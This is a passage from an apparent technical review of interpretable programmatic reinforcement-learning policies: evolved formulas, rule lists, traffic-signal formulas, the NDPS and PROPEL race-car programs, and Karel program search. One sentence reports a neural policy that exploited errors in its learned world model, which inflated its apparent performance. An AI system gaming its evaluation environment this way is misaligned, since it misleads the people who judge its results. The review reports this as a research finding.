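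A cart-pole formula that Hein, Limmer and Runkler found with the same method has four terms:

force = 6.98 × angle + 2 × tipping speed + position + 0.94 × velocity

Positive values mean right. The first term pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning, to bring the cart back under it. The second pushes harder if the pole is still falling and eases off if it is already coming back up. The third, the position term, returns the cart to the centre by first pushing it further away. If the pole is upright and still but the cart is 0.3 units right of centre, the formula pushes the cart further right, which tips the pole left. Once the pole leans left by more than 0.3/6.98 = 0.043 radians, or about 2.5 degrees (ignoring the speeds), the first term outweighs the third and the cart moves left, towards the centre, to catch the pole. The last term slows a moving cart in the same way, by first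 tipping the pole against the cart's motion.

The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that calculates a controller from a linear model of the system, gave the same four terms as the evolved formula and a similar ratio of angle to tipping speed (3.8 to 1, against 3.5 to 1 in the evolved formula). In the cart-pole simulator, the evolved formula had a penalty of 2.73, compared with 3.01 for the regulator and 3.04 for a tuned PID controller. Neural policies trained on the same data averaged 2.83 at best.

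The 2017 experiments also tested distilling a neural policy into a formula by symbolic regression. On mountain car, this worked almost as well as evolving formulas to maximize return. On cart-pole it was worse at almost every level of complexity, and on a simulated industrial plant it failed completely. Cart-pole formulas with 11 or more complexity points outperformed the neural policy when both ran in the actual simulator instead of the world model. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to exploit errors in the world model, which the formulas were too simple to do.

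A short formula can also come from studying a trained network. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers studied how a trained network adjusted the settings of an optimisation algorithm, wrote a formula by hand and then tuned it automatically. The resulting formula consistently beat the existing methods, even on problems of size 40,000.

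### Rule lists that are shorter than they look

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the agent checks in order until one applies, and it then takes that rule's action. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves such lists by changing thresholds, adding and removing rules, and joining the first part of one list to the last part of another. A list's score is its average return over five episodes, minus a penalty for each condition it contains. *BASIL* also keeps an archive of the best list for each combination of length and typical threshold, so that a list that scores well early doesn't take over the population.

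The table compares one typical run on each task with a neural policy trained by Q-learning. In acrobot, the agent must swing a two-link pendulum up to a given height by applying torque at the joint between the links.

| Task | Rules | Tests | Tests that matter | BASIL's return | Network's return | BASIL's training time | Network's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 2 | 2 | 500 | 500 | under 4 s | 63 s |
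| Mountain car | 5 | 7 | 1 | −88.7 | −108.2 | under 40 s | 184 s |
| Acrobot | 3 | 7 | 2 | −75.1 | −94.2 | under 90 s | 509 s |

The fourth column comes from working through the published lists by hand. Here is the one for mountain car, with position x and velocity v:

1. If v > 0, push right.
2. If 0.30 < x < 0.60 and v > −0.07, push left.
3. If x > 0.30, push right.
4. If x < 0.60, push left.
5. If v > −0.03, push right.
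6. Otherwise, push left.

Rule 5 never applies, because every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60. If rule 1 doesn't apply, the car is standing still or rolling left. Rule 4 then pushes it left at positions up to 0.30, and rule 2 does the same above 0.30. The only exception would be a car rolling left at its top speed of 0.07 that close to the hilltop, which doesn't happen in practice. The list therefore amounts to "push right if rolling right, otherwise push left", which is the same as the one-point formula.

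The acrobot list can also be shortened, because only one of its three rules has any effect. The first rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and the third chooses the same action as the default. The second has an effect but contains the same test twice. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe the three rules as three distinct kinds of behaviour. The penalty for extra tests evidently didn't remove the unnecessary ones, perhaps because the search stops as soon as it finds a nearly optimal policy.

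The cart-pole rule contains nothing superfluous:

If angle > −0.02 and tipping speed > −0.30, push right; otherwise, push left.

The rule pushes right when the tipping speed is above −0.30, so it does so even when the pole is slowly tipping left. Shahnazari and colleagues instead explain that it pushes right when the tipping speed is positive. The rule doesn't use the cart's position, so unlike the evolved formula, it has no term to bring a drifting cart back to the centre. It was good enough for 500 steps, but a much longer episode would be a harder test.

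### Why these tasks suit formulas

Each of the three tasks has at most six variables. The agent observes all of them, and the right action depends only on their current values. Even mountain car, where the car must first drive away from its goal, doesn't require a plan, because the car's velocity shows which part of the swing it is in. A policy makes the same kind of decision at step 10 as at step 10,000, so a longer episode doesn't require a longer formula.

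Longer episodes make the search take more computation, because each candidate has to be run for whole episodes. BASIL tests 200 rule lists per generation on five episodes each, which takes up to 500,000 steps on cart-pole. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the same procedure would take up to 100 million steps.

### When the present is not enough

In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) hid the velocities in two tasks and evolved formulas with and without memory. In acrobot, every formula without memory failed, with a best score of −250. The best formula with memory scored −110, close to the −101 of a neural policy that also had memory. In the other task, moving a weight on a spring to a target position, the best formulas scored −903 without memory and −63 with it, while the neural policy scored −73. The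 best memoryless formula for this task applied a constant force that depended only on the target position, not the weight's.

The memory consists of extra variables that change over time according to formulas of their own. The best acrobot policy has two, a and b:

- torque = 1.87a + cos(b)
- a changes at the rate 2.06 × (upper link's angle)
- b changes at the rate (upper link's angle) − 2.68

The variable a is a running total of the angle. In a regular swing, this total rises and falls in step with the velocity but with the opposite sign, so it can probably stand in for the missing measurement. The policy is still short (size 12, compared with 191 for the neural one), but a reader can't work out its action from the current observation without also knowing a and b, which depend on everything that has happened so far. Evolution also has to find several formulas that work together, and de Vries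 and colleagues found that it did so less reliably on some tasks.

The simplest alternative is to give the formula a window of past observations. In the 2017 experiments, the controller sees only part of the industrial plant's state, and the plant responds to actions with a delay. Hein, Udluft and Runkler gave their formulas six readings from each of the last 30 steps, 180 inputs in all. The evolved policies used only a few of them, such as the value of a control two to four steps earlier, and outperformed the neural policy in the simulator. But a window is practical only for the recent past, since including one reading from 5,000 steps ago would require 30,000 inputs. A running total stays the same size however long the task is, but it is a poor way to record a single event, such as picking up a key, that may affect the right action much later.

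Scenes with many objects also greatly increase the number of possible formulas. A formula with five variable slots can be filled in 1,024 ways when there are four variables to choose from. Twenty objects with two coordinates and two velocities each give 80 variables, and more than three billion ways to fill the same slots. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds formulas from an object-centric state, which makes the variables meaningful but doesn't limit their number.

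Traffic signals show one way round this, which is to apply the same short formula to each object and add up the results. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, score every movement across a junction, such as a left turn from one lane into another. One of the formulas they found is

priority = L × D²

where L is a measure of how full the incoming lane is and D is the number of vehicles near enough to cross during one green light, as a share of all vehicles at the junction. The controller adds up the priorities of all the movements that a signal setting would allow and turns on the setting with the highest total. Because of the square, a single queue counts for twice as much as two queues half its length, if L is the same for all of them. Every junction uses the same formula, so a larger road network doesn't need a longer one.

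SymLight finds its formulas by tree search, adding one token at a time and scoring each finished formula by the average travel time it produces. Its formulas gave the lowest travel times on all six road networks tested. On one network in Hangzhou, vehicles took 90 seconds on average, compared with 103 under the best neural controller. In Los Angeles the figures were 410 and 490. *GPLight+* (2025), which evolves similar formulas by genetic programming, came close in Hangzhou with 92 seconds. The method works for traffic because the value of a signal setting is roughly the sum of the values of its parts, so it wouldn't work as well for a game where a particular key opens a particular door.

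### Outside the simulator

Liao and colleagues used real traffic data, but their signals ran in a simulator. *Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2019) describes an earlier controller that uses polynomial formulas. It reduced delays by up to 19.4 per cent compared with a commonly deployed type of signal control, though this result did not come from a street trial.

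Research on heating and cooling has mostly extracted rules from an existing controller. Cho and Park (2021) used a decision tree at most four tests deep to condense a neural controller into if-then rules that building operators could apply directly. The reported 31.9 per cent reduction in energy use over three days is for the network, not the rules. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, found that in a simulated building, a neural controller and the rules extracted from it both used less energy than standard industry control sequences and kept temperatures within limits better. Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison (2020), in *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control*, tested extracted rules in the field, though the rules came from a predictive controller rather than a reinforcement learning agent.

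The clearest physical test of a learned formula is on a small machine. Hein, Limmer and Runkler built a real cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors and recorded about 17,000 steps while a person drove the cart with a game pad. They trained a world model on this data and evolved a formula in it. The sensors don't measure speeds directly, so the formula could use the readings and actions from the last ten steps, 50 inputs in total. The first formula they tried balanced the pole:

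force = 25 × angle − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + tipping speed 8 steps ago) + (position 7 steps ago) + (velocity 1 step ago)

The large first term determines most of the controller's output, as in the simulated version. The second term is harder to explain and may have a fault. If the tipping speed eight steps ago was close to −0.65, the denominator is nearly zero and the term can become very large. An engineer who notices this when reading the formula can check whether the pole ever tips at that speed, or limit the term before switching the machine on.

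## Programs that drive a simulated race car

A race car needs different kinds of response in different situations, so a program that switches between several formulas suits it better than a single formula. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework, PIRL, for finding such programs automatically. A person first chooses a domain-specific language for policies and a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The choice of sketch therefore determines in advance what counts as interpretable. The search then looks for the program within the sketch that earns the highest return.

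The main test was TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator. In its practice mode, which leaves out race strategy such as pit stops, the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and steering at every step. A lap takes many steps, but driving has little of the long-range dependence that makes a task long-horizon, because the reward arrives at every step and the right action depends mainly on where the car is and how it is moving.

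### Reading a learned program

In the TORCS sketch, a program is either a single controller or has the form "if *condition*, then *program*, else *program*", so programs can nest. A condition checks whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, and "and" or "or" can join several conditions. Every controller is a PID controller with the usual three terms. For a sensor with a target value, its output is

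c₁ × P + c₂ × I + c₃ × D

where P is the target minus the latest reading, I is the sum of the last five such errors, and D is the previous reading minus the latest one.

The language allows a policy to use events from far back in an episode, but the sketch for TORCS limits these programs to a memory of five readings.

Here is the acceleration program that the search found for a difficult track called Aalborg, in plainer notation. The variable *position* is the car's distance from the centre line, with the track's edges at −1 and 1, and *rpm* is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1.

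1. If position < 0.001 and position > −0.001,
2. then output 3.97 × (0.44 − rpm) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of 0.44 − rpm) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm).
3. Otherwise, output the same formula with 0.40 in place of 0.44.

Line 1 tests whether the car is on the centre line. If it is, line 2 adjusts the accelerator to hold the engine speed (rpm) at 0.44. If not, line 3 uses a slightly lower target of 0.40. Suppose the car is off the centre line and rpm has been 0.38 for the last five readings. The error is 0.02, so the three terms are 0.079, 0.001 and 0, and the program presses the accelerator gently, by 0.08. If rpm has instead just jumped from 0.37 to 0.38, the last term is −0.49 and the total is about −0.41, so the car stops accelerating. The large third constant mostly prevents sudden changes.

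On a track ten metres wide, the condition in line 1 holds only when the car is within five millimetres of the centre line, so line 3 probably controls the car most of the time. Verma and colleagues' results fit this reading. When they banned "if" from the sketch, the lap time on Aalborg rose by only six seconds, from 2:38.87 to 2:45.13, and on an easier track it hardly changed.

The steering program has no branches:

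steering = 0.97 × (0 − position) + 0.05 × (sum of the last five values of 0 − position) + 49.98 × (previous position − position)

One program steers the car back towards the centre line, more strongly if the car is drifting away. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 sensors, and neither sensor measures the track ahead. The car therefore can't slow down before a bend or speed up for a straight. A reader can see this in a few lines of code, and it helps to explain how the programs performed.

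Verma and colleagues also used a solver to prove some properties of the acceleration program. If the last six rpm readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The acceleration also always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but they concede that this bound is of little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips actions to a much smaller range. The proofs don't include the car's physics, so they don't show that the car stays on the track.

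### How NDPS finds a program

The search method is called NDPS, for neurally directed program search. Like VIPER, it starts with a neural teacher and then works through these steps:

1. Train a neural policy by reinforcement learning and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. List program templates that the sketch allows, shortest first, with blanks for the constants.
3. Fill in the constants so that each program's actions are as close as possible to the teacher's. Race the best imitators and keep the one with the highest return.
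4. Drive a lap with the current program, and add the readings it met to the data, along with the actions the teacher would have taken.
5. List variants of the current program by removing parts of it and regrowing them from the grammar. Tune their constants and pick the variant closest to the teacher on all the data.
6. Race the new program. If its return is higher, go back to step 4. Otherwise, stop and return the previous program.

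NDPS tunes the constants with *Bayesian optimisation*. This method uses the values tried so far to build a statistical model of how the error depends on the constants, then uses the model to choose the next values to try. It suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Step 4 is the same remedy DAgger uses when an imitator strays into unfamiliar states.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds for NDPS and for versions with one part removed. A dash means that 12 hours of search did not find a program that could finish the race.

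| Policy | G-Track-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
| NDPS without step 4 | – | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | – | – |

The programs were slower than the network, especially on the harder track, but the search did much worse without a teacher. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the way return adds up rewards over a long period and can vary irregularly when a program changes slightly. Distance from the teacher is an easier target because it can be measured one action at a time. The sketch was even more important, because without it the space of possible programs was so large that the search was extremely unlikely to find a good one.

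### PROPEL and the representation gap

Imitating a teacher can also misdirect the search because, as with small decision trees, the program that best imitates a network may be a poor policy. Researchers call the student's inability to express its teacher's policy the *representation gap* and the return lost in copying the *distillation gap*.

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, measured how much performance can be lost through imitation. On half-cheetah, the simulated runner, their neural teacher had a return of 14,627, and a program distilled from it by NDPS reached only 3,569. A program in the same language trained directly on the reward reached 10,773, so the language could express a much better program than the one imitation produced. A VIPER tree reached 2,810 in this comparison, whereas a half-cheetah tree in the original VIPER experiments kept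 96 per cent of its teacher's return. That earlier teacher had a return of only 4,189, so the stronger teacher may have been harder to copy, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

PROPEL is an attempt to narrow the gap by keeping the teacher close to what a program can express. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a program and train a network to correct it. The combined policy is

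h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small number that limits the correction. For example, if the program steers by −0.10, the network suggests adding 0.30 and λ is 0.1, the car steers by −0.07. Each round has two steps:

1. *Update.* Hold the program fixed and train the network by reinforcement learning, so that the combined policy earns a higher return.
2. *Project.* Search for a new program that imitates the combined policy, much as NDPS imitates its teacher.

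The new program replaces the old one and the next round begins. Gradient training can't adjust the program's structure directly, so the network finds an improved policy and the projection turns that policy back into a program. The teacher is the last program plus a small correction, so it is never far from a policy the language can express.

Verma and colleagues proved that, over T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds the cost of the best possible program by at most roughly

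σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here ε is the error in the projection, σ measures the noise in the network's training signal, and β is the systematic error in that signal. The errors do not accumulate across rounds, but the proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in practice. The noise σ can also grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, so the guarantee may be very weak for long tasks. A smaller λ reduces the noise but introduces some systematic error.

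The TORCS experiments compared the methods on five tracks with 25 training runs each. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. An entry of "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs did not complete a lap.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
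| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 257 (16%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than those of NDPS on every track and crashed much less often. NDPS's programs failed exactly as often as the network they learned from, presumably because they couldn't learn to finish a lap when the network didn't finish one.

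But PROPEL started from the slow, safe controller in the second column, which a person had written. When Verma and colleagues started it from the trained network instead, its programs crashed in 68 per cent of runs on Ruudskogen and 92 per cent on Alpine-2, the same as the network. The success on the two hardest tracks therefore depended heavily on the hand-written controller. A NeurIPS reviewer also objected that a single environment was not enough to evaluate the method. The paper does include two small control tasks, and on mountain car with continuous actions PROPEL's program scored 95.6, compared with 67.0 for NDPS and 97.2 for a network. But Qiu and Zhu's own version of PROPEL did not significantly improve on NDPS in their tasks.

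Qiu and Zhu's alternative does not use a teacher. It gives a weight to every choice the grammar allows, such as whether to add another "if", and trains these weights along with the program's constants. After training, it keeps the most heavily weighted choices. Training requires soft conditions, as in Silva and colleagues' smooth decision trees. The finished program keeps these conditions, so a reader has to work out several branches and blend their results.

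Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, searched for programs without a teacher in 14 games, including pursuit, navigation and football. They point out that imitation requires a language rich enough to mimic the network, whereas direct search also works in a deliberately restricted one. Their language is compact, and dozens of rules stop the search from testing redundant programs. For example, "if not b, then X, else Y" is banned because it is equivalent to "if b, then Y, else X". Plain enumeration on a laptop often found good policies more efficiently than a coding agent working alone, and combining the two worked best. Direct search can therefore work, despite NDPS's poor results without a teacher, but it depends heavily on the language.

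### Do programs generalise better than networks?

The best-known claim from this work is that programs generalize better than neural networks to tracks not used in training. In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained policies on G-Track-1 and tested them on G-Track-2 and E-Road. They also trained policies on Aalborg and tested them on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. The NDPS programs finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on each one after between 1,608 and 3,232 metres. The programs also steered more smoothly and tolerated faulty sensors better. When the rpm and position sensors failed half of the time on G-Track-1, the network's car crashed after 21 metres and the program's after 1,976.

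The 2019 results are less one-sided. Five tracks give 20 ways to train on one and test on another. By the standard used in the table above, PROPEL's programs crashed on 10 of the 20 and the networks on 18. In eight of these pairings, the training track was Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, which the networks trained there mostly couldn't finish, so their failures on other tracks are weak evidence about generalisation. In the other 12, programs succeeded in five and networks in two. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their programs' ability to generalise leaves much room for improvement.

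There is also a simpler explanation than the form of the policy. The programs drive slowly, and a slow car is more likely to get round an unfamiliar bend. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this by training networks with a more cautious reward. The reward at each step is

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

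where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the others penalise moving sideways and being off-centre. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5.

If the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V × (β − |d|). The edges of the track are at |d| = 1, so driving faster raises the score anywhere on the track under the original reward (β = 1), but only in the middle half under the cautious one (β = 0.5). A car 0.6 from the centre gains 0.4 points per unit of speed under the original reward but loses 0.1 under the cautious one, which makes it better to slow down.

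The next table gives the lap times. The percentages are the share of cautious networks that finished the new track, out of those that had learned to finish their training track.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
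| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The same kind of network, with the same sensors and training algorithm, finished all four new tracks after a change to one number in the reward, so the original networks did not crash simply because they were networks. The cautious networks were also faster than the program on Aalborg and on both tracks used to test the policies trained there.

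However, the networks were much less reliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg, so the two perfect scores are based on four networks. Failures show up in training, so an engineer could discard them before trying a new track, but would need to train several networks to get a good one. The NDPS programs generalised in all three runs, though that is also a small sample.

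Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the programs would lose their advantage if NDPS and PROPEL found faster ones for the training tracks. The 2019 results weakly suggest this, since PROPEL's programs for Aalborg were faster than those of NDPS but usually crashed on Alpine-2, where the 2018 programs had finished.

An earlier version of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training conditions) suggests that programs also benefit from using few inputs, because a network with access to every sensor can pick up accidental patterns that hold only on the training track. Giving the network fewer inputs closed most of the gap with programs on tasks for Karel, the simulated robot, but neither kind of policy generalised reliably on a parking task. The later version concludes that suitably trained networks can match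 or exceed programs on these benchmarks.

Rajabpour and colleagues nevertheless expect programs to beat networks on tasks that require data structures such as stacks and queues. A stack returns the item added last, and a queue returns the item added first. Programmers use both to keep track of places still to explore, and networks have trouble learning to imitate them. The researchers built a maze with wide corridors, where simple rules such as following the right-hand wall don't work. They had a language model write and revise Python programs for it, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that uses a queue to explore outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze, both on the original 20-by-20 grid and on a 100-by-100 one, while networks with memory solved only about a tenth of them.

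The comparison is unfair, though. The program could look up every wall and the position of the goal before its first move, while the network apparently had only the neighbouring cells and its own last action. Rajabpour and colleagues had objected to earlier experiments because they, too, gave the two kinds of policy different information. Their argument about stacks and queues may well be right, but testing it properly would require giving the network the same map.

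## Karel the robot: from short programs to tasks of thousands of steps

The race-car programs contain no loops, and the simulator reruns the whole program at every step to get the next action. A program for the simulated robot Karel runs only once per episode, and its loops can produce hundreds of actions from a few lines. Karel is therefore a good test of whether a short program can perform a long task.

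Richard Pattis designed Karel in 1981 to teach programming to beginners. The robot has five actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. A program can test whether the square in front, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether the robot's own square has a marker. It combines these actions and tests with "if", "while" and "repeat". The version in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), which later researchers built on, has no variables or subroutines, so a program can't store a number or a location. Its only memory is the line it has reached, the number of repeats left, and any markers it has put on the grid.

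In a task called FourCorner, Karel has to put a marker in each corner. The following program does this, and is adapted from a solution that Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand for *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*:

1. While there is no marker here, do lines 2 and 3.
2. While the front is clear, move.
3. If there is no marker here, put one down, turn left and move.

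Suppose Karel starts in the bottom-left corner, facing right, on a grid with ten free squares along each side. Line 2 moves it nine squares to the bottom-right corner. There is no marker there, so line 3 puts one down, turns Karel to face up and moves it one square. Karel is no longer on a marker, so the loop starts again. After marking the fourth corner, Karel walks on to the bottom-right corner, and the program stops because Karel is standing on the first marker it put down.

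That takes 53 actions. On a 100 by 100 grid, including the outer walls, the same program takes 493. The program is still 26 tokens long, counting brackets, so a longer task in Karel doesn't necessarily need a longer program.

### LEAPS: searching a space of programs

It is hard to learn such a program one token at a time. Trivedi and colleagues trained a network to do this from reward alone, and it rarely produced loops or conditions. They think this is because single actions bring rewards sooner. Their own method, LEAPS, separates learning to write programs from solving a task:

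1. Generate 50,000 random Karel programs of up to 44 tokens, without reference to any task.
2. Train one network, the encoder, to turn each program into a list of 256 numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn the list back into a program.
3. During this training, push programs that behave alike towards similar lists. "Move, move" and "repeat twice: move", for example, should end up close together.
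4. For each new task, search for a list of numbers whose program earns a high return.

Step 4 uses the *cross-entropy method*. It starts from one point in the space of lists and adds random noise to get a batch of nearby points. It decodes each point into a program, runs it and records its return. The average of the best few points becomes the centre of the next batch. The method only requires running programs, so it doesn't matter that a program's return can jump when one token changes.

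Trivedi and colleagues print one such search, on a task called StairClimber, where Karel has to climb a staircase to a marker. After 22 rounds it settled on this program:

1. While there is no marker here, turn right and move.
2. While the right is clear, turn left and move.

Line 2 starts only after Karel has reached the marker, so it can't earn any reward. Like the rule lists that BASIL evolves, programs found by search can contain parts that look meaningful but do nothing useful. One of the FourCorner programs had more than 20 right turns in a row, although four are enough to return Karel to its original direction.

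LEAPS solved StairClimber and a maze task completely, and its programs still solved them on grids of 100 by 100. VIPER's decision tree scored only 0.02 out of 1 on StairClimber. The tree saw only the squares next to Karel and had no memory, so it had to take the same action whenever those squares looked the same. LEAPS was much weaker on tasks that need nested loops. In Harvester, where Karel collects a marker from every square, its best program was just a list of actions.

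The limit on program length helped. When Trivedi and colleagues let LEAPS write programs of up to 100 tokens, it produced long lists of repeated moves for several tasks, where a loop would have been much shorter. Under a tight limit, a program can produce enough actions only by using loops.

Trivedi and colleagues also asked three people who could program but did not know Karel's language to improve three mediocre LEAPS programs. The participants made at most three edits per program and raised the average return from 0.25 to 0.75 on FourCorner, from 0.47 to 0.85 on Harvester and from 0.86 to 0.95 on a third task. One successful repair of the FourCorner program wrapped its last lines in "repeat four times: move nine squares, put down a marker, turn right". The repaired program scored 1.00, but the number nine is specific to one grid size. Three people are too few to draw strong conclusions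 about readers in general.

### HPRL: chaining five programs

LEAPS can't write programs much longer or more complex than its random training examples. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, address this limit by running several programs in a row. Their method, HPRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a network called a meta-policy. The network receives the current grid and outputs a point in a space like that of LEAPS, compressed to 64 dimensions. The decoder turns the point into a program of up to 40 tokens, and Karel runs it for at most 100 actions. The network then receives the new grid and picks another program, repeating this until it has picked five.

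This also helps the network learn what earned a reward. LEAPS scores a whole program by its total return, so a good first half gets no credit if the second half ruins the result. HPRL gets a separate reward for each of the five programs. When Liu and colleagues held back all the rewards until the fifth program finished, learning took longer.

The first six tasks in the table come from Trivedi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues added the last four, which are harder. The highest possible return is 1. The neural policy's scores on the harder tasks come from *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

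| Task | What Karel has to do | Neural policy | LEAPS | HPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Climb stairs to a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | Find a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | Mark every corner | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | Add a marker to each one in the bottom row | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | Collect a marker from every square | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
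| CleanHouse | Collect ten markers around a flat | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Fetch a key, then take it to the next room | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OneStroke | Visit every square once | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Seeder | Put exactly one marker on every square | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Snake | Collect 20 markers without hitting a growing tail | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

HPRL solved all six of the original tasks but did less well on the harder set. In DoorKey, picking up the key earns 0.50 and delivering it earns another 0.50, so both program methods got stuck after the first stage. On the other three tasks the neural policy beat HPRL, a comparison that Liu and colleagues did not make. The neural policy probably benefited from receiving the whole grid as input. A Karel program can test only the squares next to the robot, which is a serious handicap when the robot must avoid a tail 20 squares long.

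Chaining also makes the policy harder to read. The meta-policy observes the grid before choosing each program, so it may choose different programs for different starting grids. The five programs therefore show only what the policy did in one episode, and the rule for choosing them is still encoded in a neural network.

Chaining does not remove the limit on length either. Liu and colleagues tested how well LEAPS and HPRL could reproduce the behaviour of fixed sequences of actions. For sequences of 25 actions, the two methods matched the target about equally well, with scores of 0.59 and 0.60. At 100 actions, LEAPS scored 0.13 and HPRL scored 0.26, which is twice as high but still a poor match. According to Lin and colleagues, methods of this kind had produced only programs of fewer than 120 tokens, for tasks of fewer than 400 steps.

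### State machines and the parked car

Another way to lengthen behaviour is to let a policy return to something it has done before. A *state machine policy* has a few named modes, each with its own behaviour, and conditions for switching between them. Inala, Bastani and colleagues developed a way to learn such policies in 2020. Rajabpour and colleagues explain it with a car that has to get out of a parking space between two others:

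- **Mode 1:** drive forwards, steering left. If the car in front is 0.30 or less away, switch to mode 2.
- **Mode 2:** drive backwards, steering right. When the car behind gets too close, switch back to mode 1.
- **Mode 3:** once the front of the car is clear of the one ahead, straighten up and finish.

A driver may have to go back and forth ten times in a tight space but only twice in a wide one. The same machine handles both cases, because the conditions determine the number of repetitions.

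Inala and colleagues learn the machine by alternating between a teacher and a student. The teacher, which has no loops, looks for a good sequence of actions for each starting position while staying close to what the student would do, for the same reason as in PROPEL. The student groups the teacher's actions into modes and searches for conditions that explain the switches between them. The teacher then improves its sequences, and the cycle repeats.

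Lin and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The teacher needs an accurate model of how the world responds, and each mode can hold only a very simple action, such as a constant one. Trivedi and colleagues add that the number of possible switches grows with the square of the number of modes.

Learning these state machines is also unreliable. A correct one generalises very well, but the search seldom found one in experiments by Rajabpour and colleagues. They trained 30 machines on parking spaces 12 to 13.5 units long and tested them on tighter ones of 11 to 12 units. Two got out of all 100 training spaces, and two got out of all 100 test spaces. Of 15 neural policies trained by Q-learning, six solved every training space but none solved every test space. The neural policies still had a slightly higher average success rate in the tighter spaces, at 18 per cent against 16 for the state machines.

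### POMP: programs as modes

Lin and colleagues combined the two ideas in the *program machine policy* (POMP), a state machine in which each mode is a whole Karel program instead of a single action. They searched the space of programs from LEAPS for three or five modes, depending on the task. The modes must meet three requirements.

Each program has to be *effective*, which means that it earns some reward. The modes also have to be *diverse*, since five copies of the best program would be no better than one. The search therefore multiplies each candidate's return by

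1 / (1 + eᶜ)

where c measures how closely the candidate's list of numbers resembles that of any mode already chosen. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The factor is 0.27 for a copy and 0.50 for an unrelated program, so a copy has to earn nearly twice as much to be chosen.

Finally, the modes have to be compatible. A program might do well alone but leave Karel in a corner where the next program can't start properly. To avoid this, the search runs each candidate in random sequences of at least ten programs, alongside the modes already chosen, and scores it by the average return. On the Farmer task, the finished policy scored 0.62 with this compatibility test and 0.03 without it.

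Lin and colleagues then train a network to do the switching. The network takes the grid and the current mode and outputs a probability for each possible next mode, including one that ends the episode. The chosen program runs until it finishes or reaches 200 actions, and then the network chooses again. The network may therefore make far fewer than 3,000 decisions in a 3,000-step episode, which makes it easier to learn which decisions led to reward.

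Of the ten older tasks, POMP solved the original six and DoorKey, where the earlier program methods had got stuck. It scored 0.97 on Seeder but only 0.62 on OneStroke and 0.36 on Snake, so the neural policy still scored higher on those two.

### Karel-Long

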